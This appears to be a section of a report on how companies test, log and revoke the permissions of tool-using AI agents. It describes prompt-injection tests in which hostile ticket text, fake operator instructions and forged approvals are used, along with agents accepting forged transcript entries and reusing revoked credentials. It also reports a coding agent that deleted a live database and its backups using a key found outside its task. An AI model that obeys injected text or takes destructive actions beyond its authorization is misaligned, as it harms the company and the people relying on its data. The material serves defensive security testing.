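| Maximum completed effect | The most serious outcome before someone or something else has to decide | A bad draft | A message the company can't recall |

In both cases, limiting the agent to the ticket it is answering reduces how far damage can spread. The greatest effect the agent can complete changes only if someone else must approve the message before it is sent.

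### A test table for the support agent

Suppose the company requires both the agent and its caller to have permission, and also limits the agent to the ticket in question. A tester can write down the expected answers before running anything:

| Caller | Module | Operation | Expected answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Support | Read ticket 4127, which she asked about | Allow | The task requires it |
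| Clerk | Support | Read ticket 4090, from another customer | Refuse | It is outside the task |
| Clerk | Support | Save a draft on ticket 4127 | Allow | The task requires it |
| Clerk | Sales | Read a contract | Refuse | Neither she nor the agent may |
| HR manager | HR | Read Tom's personnel record | Refuse | She may, but the agent may not |
| HR manager | Support | Save a draft | Refuse | The agent may, but she may not |
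| Outside customer | Support | Start the agent | Refuse | Only employees may call it |

The table needs some permitted operations, because a broken tool that refused everything would pass a test that only checked for refusals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking that the ordinary identity fails at the forbidden action, and that an identity with extra permission succeeds at the one action it is for but still fails at neighbouring destructive ones. If the clerk lets the agent read one contract for ten minutes, the tester should read that contract, then try to change it, and then try to read another customer's.

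A refusal shows that a boundary works only if it comes from the system that enforces the boundary. In a chat window, a lost connection or an apology from the model can look much like that refusal. The tester should also check afterwards that the record hasn't changed.

Three callers, three modules and four operations make 36 combinations, few enough for a script to test after every change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises repeating the tests whenever a role, scope, delegation path or tool changes, because platforms can alter these in a system that already works.

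### Combined tools, hostile text and withdrawn permissions

The tests in the table check one call at a time, but two permitted calls can together produce a forbidden result. OpenAI's guide treats tests of such combinations as security tests in their own right. A company with many tools may have to start with pairs in which one tool reads sensitive data and the other writes to a place many people can read.

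A tester could put an invented phrase, such as "purple anchor 62", in a fictitious employee's HR record and let the agents do their usual work for a day. If a support clerk's account can then find the phrase in a ticket, data has crossed from HR to support, whichever tools carried it. Not finding the phrase is weaker evidence that the boundary held, because an agent might have reworded it.

To test the effect of hostile text, the tester can add a line to a test ticket asking for other customers' tickets, then run the test once with the real model and once with a script that always obeys. The first run shows whether the model follows the instruction, and the second shows what happens if it does. The tests in *KedgeFlow* include fake operating instructions to take a protected server out of use and a fake tool result showing an administrator's approval for an action. In these tests, a script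 sent the forbidden request, and the control layer allowed no unauthorised change. Other tests altered a request after it was authorised or tried to use a single-use permission twice at once.

Permissions also change while an agent is working. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests automated reviewers by changing only the permission for an operation. A reviewer that gives the same answer both times is probably judging how dangerous the operation looks rather than whether it is allowed.

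The same method works for the platform's own checks. The tester reads a contract, removes the permission to read it and tries again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests a harder test, in which an agent saves its credentials and tries to reuse them after the company revokes its access. The tester should also ask the agent about the contract's contents, since it may still have them in memory.

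### What 300 clean trials prove

A company may also want to know how often the model itself misbehaves. Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate per trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials. For an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day, the bounds are:

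| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Testing an agent with 300 rewordings of one hostile ticket provides much weaker evidence than testing it with 300 different attacks, because a model that resists one rewording will probably resist the others.

Even the 1% bound applies only to inputs like those in the test, and an attacker who adapts will look for tickets that make the model fail. A model could fail on only one ticket in a million and still fail every time the attacker sends that ticket. The zero scores that some defences achieved on AgentDojo have the same limitation.

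Fixed rules need fewer repeated tests. For example, a few well-chosen cases can test a rule that compares two ticket numbers. Testers' time is better spent finding every other route to the ticket, such as a search tool, a flow with system rights or another agent.

### Looking for dangerous combinations of agents

An organisation with dozens of agents cannot test every combination live. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes finding suspicious combinations through static analysis, which examines the permission settings without running the agents.

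Suppose the support agent can write notes on tickets, and a finance agent reads those notes before approving refunds. The support agent can't approve a refund, but a misleading note might get one approved. Parisel calls this decision manipulation. The method looks for it as follows:

1. An administrator arranges the company's records in a tree, with the whole company at the top and divisions, departments and teams below it.
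2. Software connects two agents if one can write to a record that the other reads, or if they can send each other messages. It treats messages as a two-way connection, because even a reply could contain a hostile instruction.
3. It keeps only connections between agents whose permissions reach far enough across the tree.
4. It follows the remaining connections and adds to each agent's permissions those of every agent it can influence.
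5. It reports an agent that can influence whoever approves its access, an approver that can influence the agent it approves, and connected agents that together reach areas the company wants to keep apart.

Step 3 uses a distance between two records, in which *D* is the level of the smallest unit that contains both:

distance = sensitivity multiplier × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

The multiplier runs from 1 for ordinary records to 2 for the most sensitive. With a multiplier of 1.75, the distances are:

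| Smallest unit containing both records | *D* | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 0 | 0.875 |
| A division, such as operations | 1 | 0.219 |
| A department, such as finance | 2 | 0.055 |
| A team within finance | 3 | 0.014 |

Parisel's example has ten agents. It keeps connections with a distance of at least 0.219 and limits each agent's reach to 0.5. The analysis finds two pairs of agents that are dangerous together, although all four agents stay within the individual limit and would have passed separate reviews. In one pair, an agent supplies the evidence that the other uses to decide on the first agent's access. In the other pair, an agent that can authorise access to a software release can also influence the agent that reads the release.

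The example is invented, so it doesn't show how many of the flagged combinations would be dangerous in a real company. The method ignores the order of actions and any delay in revocation. It sets the distance between reading a record and deleting it to zero, because both actions concern the same record. It also needs an accurate tree, accurate sensitivity labels and a list of which approvals unlock which records.

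The cut-off in step 3 can also make the analysis miss a risk. If the agent that requests refunds and the agent that approves them both work only with finance records, the distance is about 0.055, so the analysis drops the connection without checking whether one agent can manipulate the other. Lowering the cut-off would restore the connection but leave more connections to review.

For 50 agents with 20 permissions each, the analysis requires at most 50 × 49 × 20 × 20 = 980,000 comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. Preparing the tree and the labels takes people much longer. The method seems most useful for choosing which combinations to test live.

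### What a log must record

When a test or a real task goes wrong, the log should show on whose authority the agent acted. If the support agent tries to open another customer's ticket, an entry based on OpenAI's minimum list might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The person or system that started the work | The clerk |
| The agent and its task | Support agent, reply to ticket 4127 |
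| The action and its target | Read ticket 4090 |
| The decision, with the rule or approval behind it | Refused, because the task covers only ticket 4127 |
| The effect | None |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* requires logs to record blocked attempts as well as completed actions. Several refusals in a row may be the first sign of a hostile ticket, and a log of only completed actions would not show them.

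The log should also record the approval of an action separately from its outcome. If the clerk approves a reply but the mail service fails, an investigator who sees only "approved" in the log could assume the customer received the reply.

The agent shouldn't be the only source of its own log. In the *Ring-0 by Default* experiments, all three coding agents resumed work from a saved conversation and accepted a forged entry in it as a message from the user. A transcript that an agent or an intruder can edit is poor evidence of what the user asked for. The gateway and the system that holds the record can supply more reliable entries.

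Logs can themselves leak data. OpenAI advises recording the details of each decision and references to any sensitive content, but as little of the content itself as possible. An investigator needs to know that the agent opened Tom's record, but the log can leave out his diagnosis.

### Why stopping an agent leaves some of its authority in place

Once a company detects a problem, it has to stop the agent's work and separately revoke the agent's authority. Ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, and revoking the token doesn't stop work that has already begun.

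*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a company only appears to have stopped an agent. The agent puts a job in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The company then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process end. But the queue has already accepted the job, so another program can pick it up and complete the reservation.

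| What the company sees | What it establishes | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmation of cancellation | A service accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work already passed on may finish |
| The process ends | That process has stopped | Remote tasks and queued jobs may continue |
| The token is revoked | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from it and jobs already accepted may still work |

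A report that an agent has stopped can be wrong. *Ring-0 by Default* describes a case in which the task number identified only a wrapper around the running process, so the process could continue after the software reported a stop. According to Zhu and Wang, Khan's *Stop Means Stop* (2026) measured similar failures in agent frameworks, including work that continued after a cancellation or a timeout.

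The proposed remedy is a fence at the service that would carry out the action. From a recorded moment, the service refuses anything that depends on the withdrawn authorization. In tests, a scheduled job still took effect late in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that withdrew the authorization without a fence. The service rejected the job in two runs with a fence, in one with a restart and in one with a leftover process. These small tests used no real outside services, so they support the reasoning but don't show how well the remedy would work with a company's suppliers.

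For services that offer no fence and no way to check what happened, Zhu and Wang's method returns "indeterminate" and never treats a timeout as proof that the work has stopped. It also avoids shutting down everything the agent touched, because a program that several agents share may be working for somebody else under a separate authorization.

### A refund that may already have gone through

Suppose finance approves a $500 refund and an agent sends it to the payment service at 14:00. The connection fails, and the agent receives no answer. At 14:02 a supervisor discovers that the claim was fraudulent and revokes the agent's permission to pay refunds. What this achieves depends on how far the refund has got:

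| State of the refund | What revocation prevents | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet sent | The payment | Nothing has happened yet |
| Sent, outcome unknown | Another attempt with that permission | The service may have paid, or may still pay |
| Paid | Further refunds | The money has left the account |

At 14:02 the supervisor knows only that the refund is in the second state. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording the request, the authorization behind it and the fact that its outcome is unknown. The company should then ask the payment service what happened and, if the service supports it, cancel the request. It should keep the $500 reserved until it gets an answer, as with the headset order.

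A service that detects duplicate requests can make an authorised retry safe, even if it doesn't reveal whether the first request succeeded. If a service can neither cancel a request nor report its status, someone in finance may have to watch the bank account to see whether a payment goes through.

A company may recover a refund that an agent issued by mistake, but it can't recall a salary list that the agent has emailed to a stranger. Revoking the agent's access after that only protects against further disclosures.

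OpenAI recommends practising the response before an agent gets broad autonomy, with drills that include a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. It limits automatic responses to containment steps people have approved in advance and leaves serious or unclear incidents to people. After a drill, the tester can repeat the tests in the table with the old credentials, and the platform should now refuse every one. The tester should also wait to see whether a queued job still takes effect.

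### How late companies notice

Many companies would be slow to start this response, according to a survey of 2,254 IT and security leaders that Delinea (2026) published on 29 September. Of these leaders, 87% said an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?* reports that about three quarters of that 87% had confirmed it, which would be roughly 65% of all respondents. Only 19% noticed such access as it happened, and 55% took a day or longer to notice.

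Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of the IT leaders surveyed had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended. Some could revoke credentials immediately but needed longer to end the session. Only 36% could always identify who had authorised access to sensitive data.

Based on the survey, Delinea recommends authorising agents' access at the moment they act, and it sells software that does this. The survey answers are self-reported, and companies with poor monitoring can't report what they didn't notice.

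Another vendor found a similar weakness. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 32% of companies said they could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. These answers may look better than Delinea's because they describe what companies think they can do, not what happened last time. Organisations are also slow to respond to identity attacks in general. In a SANS survey, 68% detected such attacks within 24 hours and 55% contained them in that time.

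An agent can do serious damage much faster than that. Clubic reports that in April 2026, a coding agent working in a test environment at PocketOS ran into a credential error, found a key unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. Even the fastest companies in these surveys probably wouldn't have stopped it in time, but a key without permission to delete the live database would have prevented the loss.
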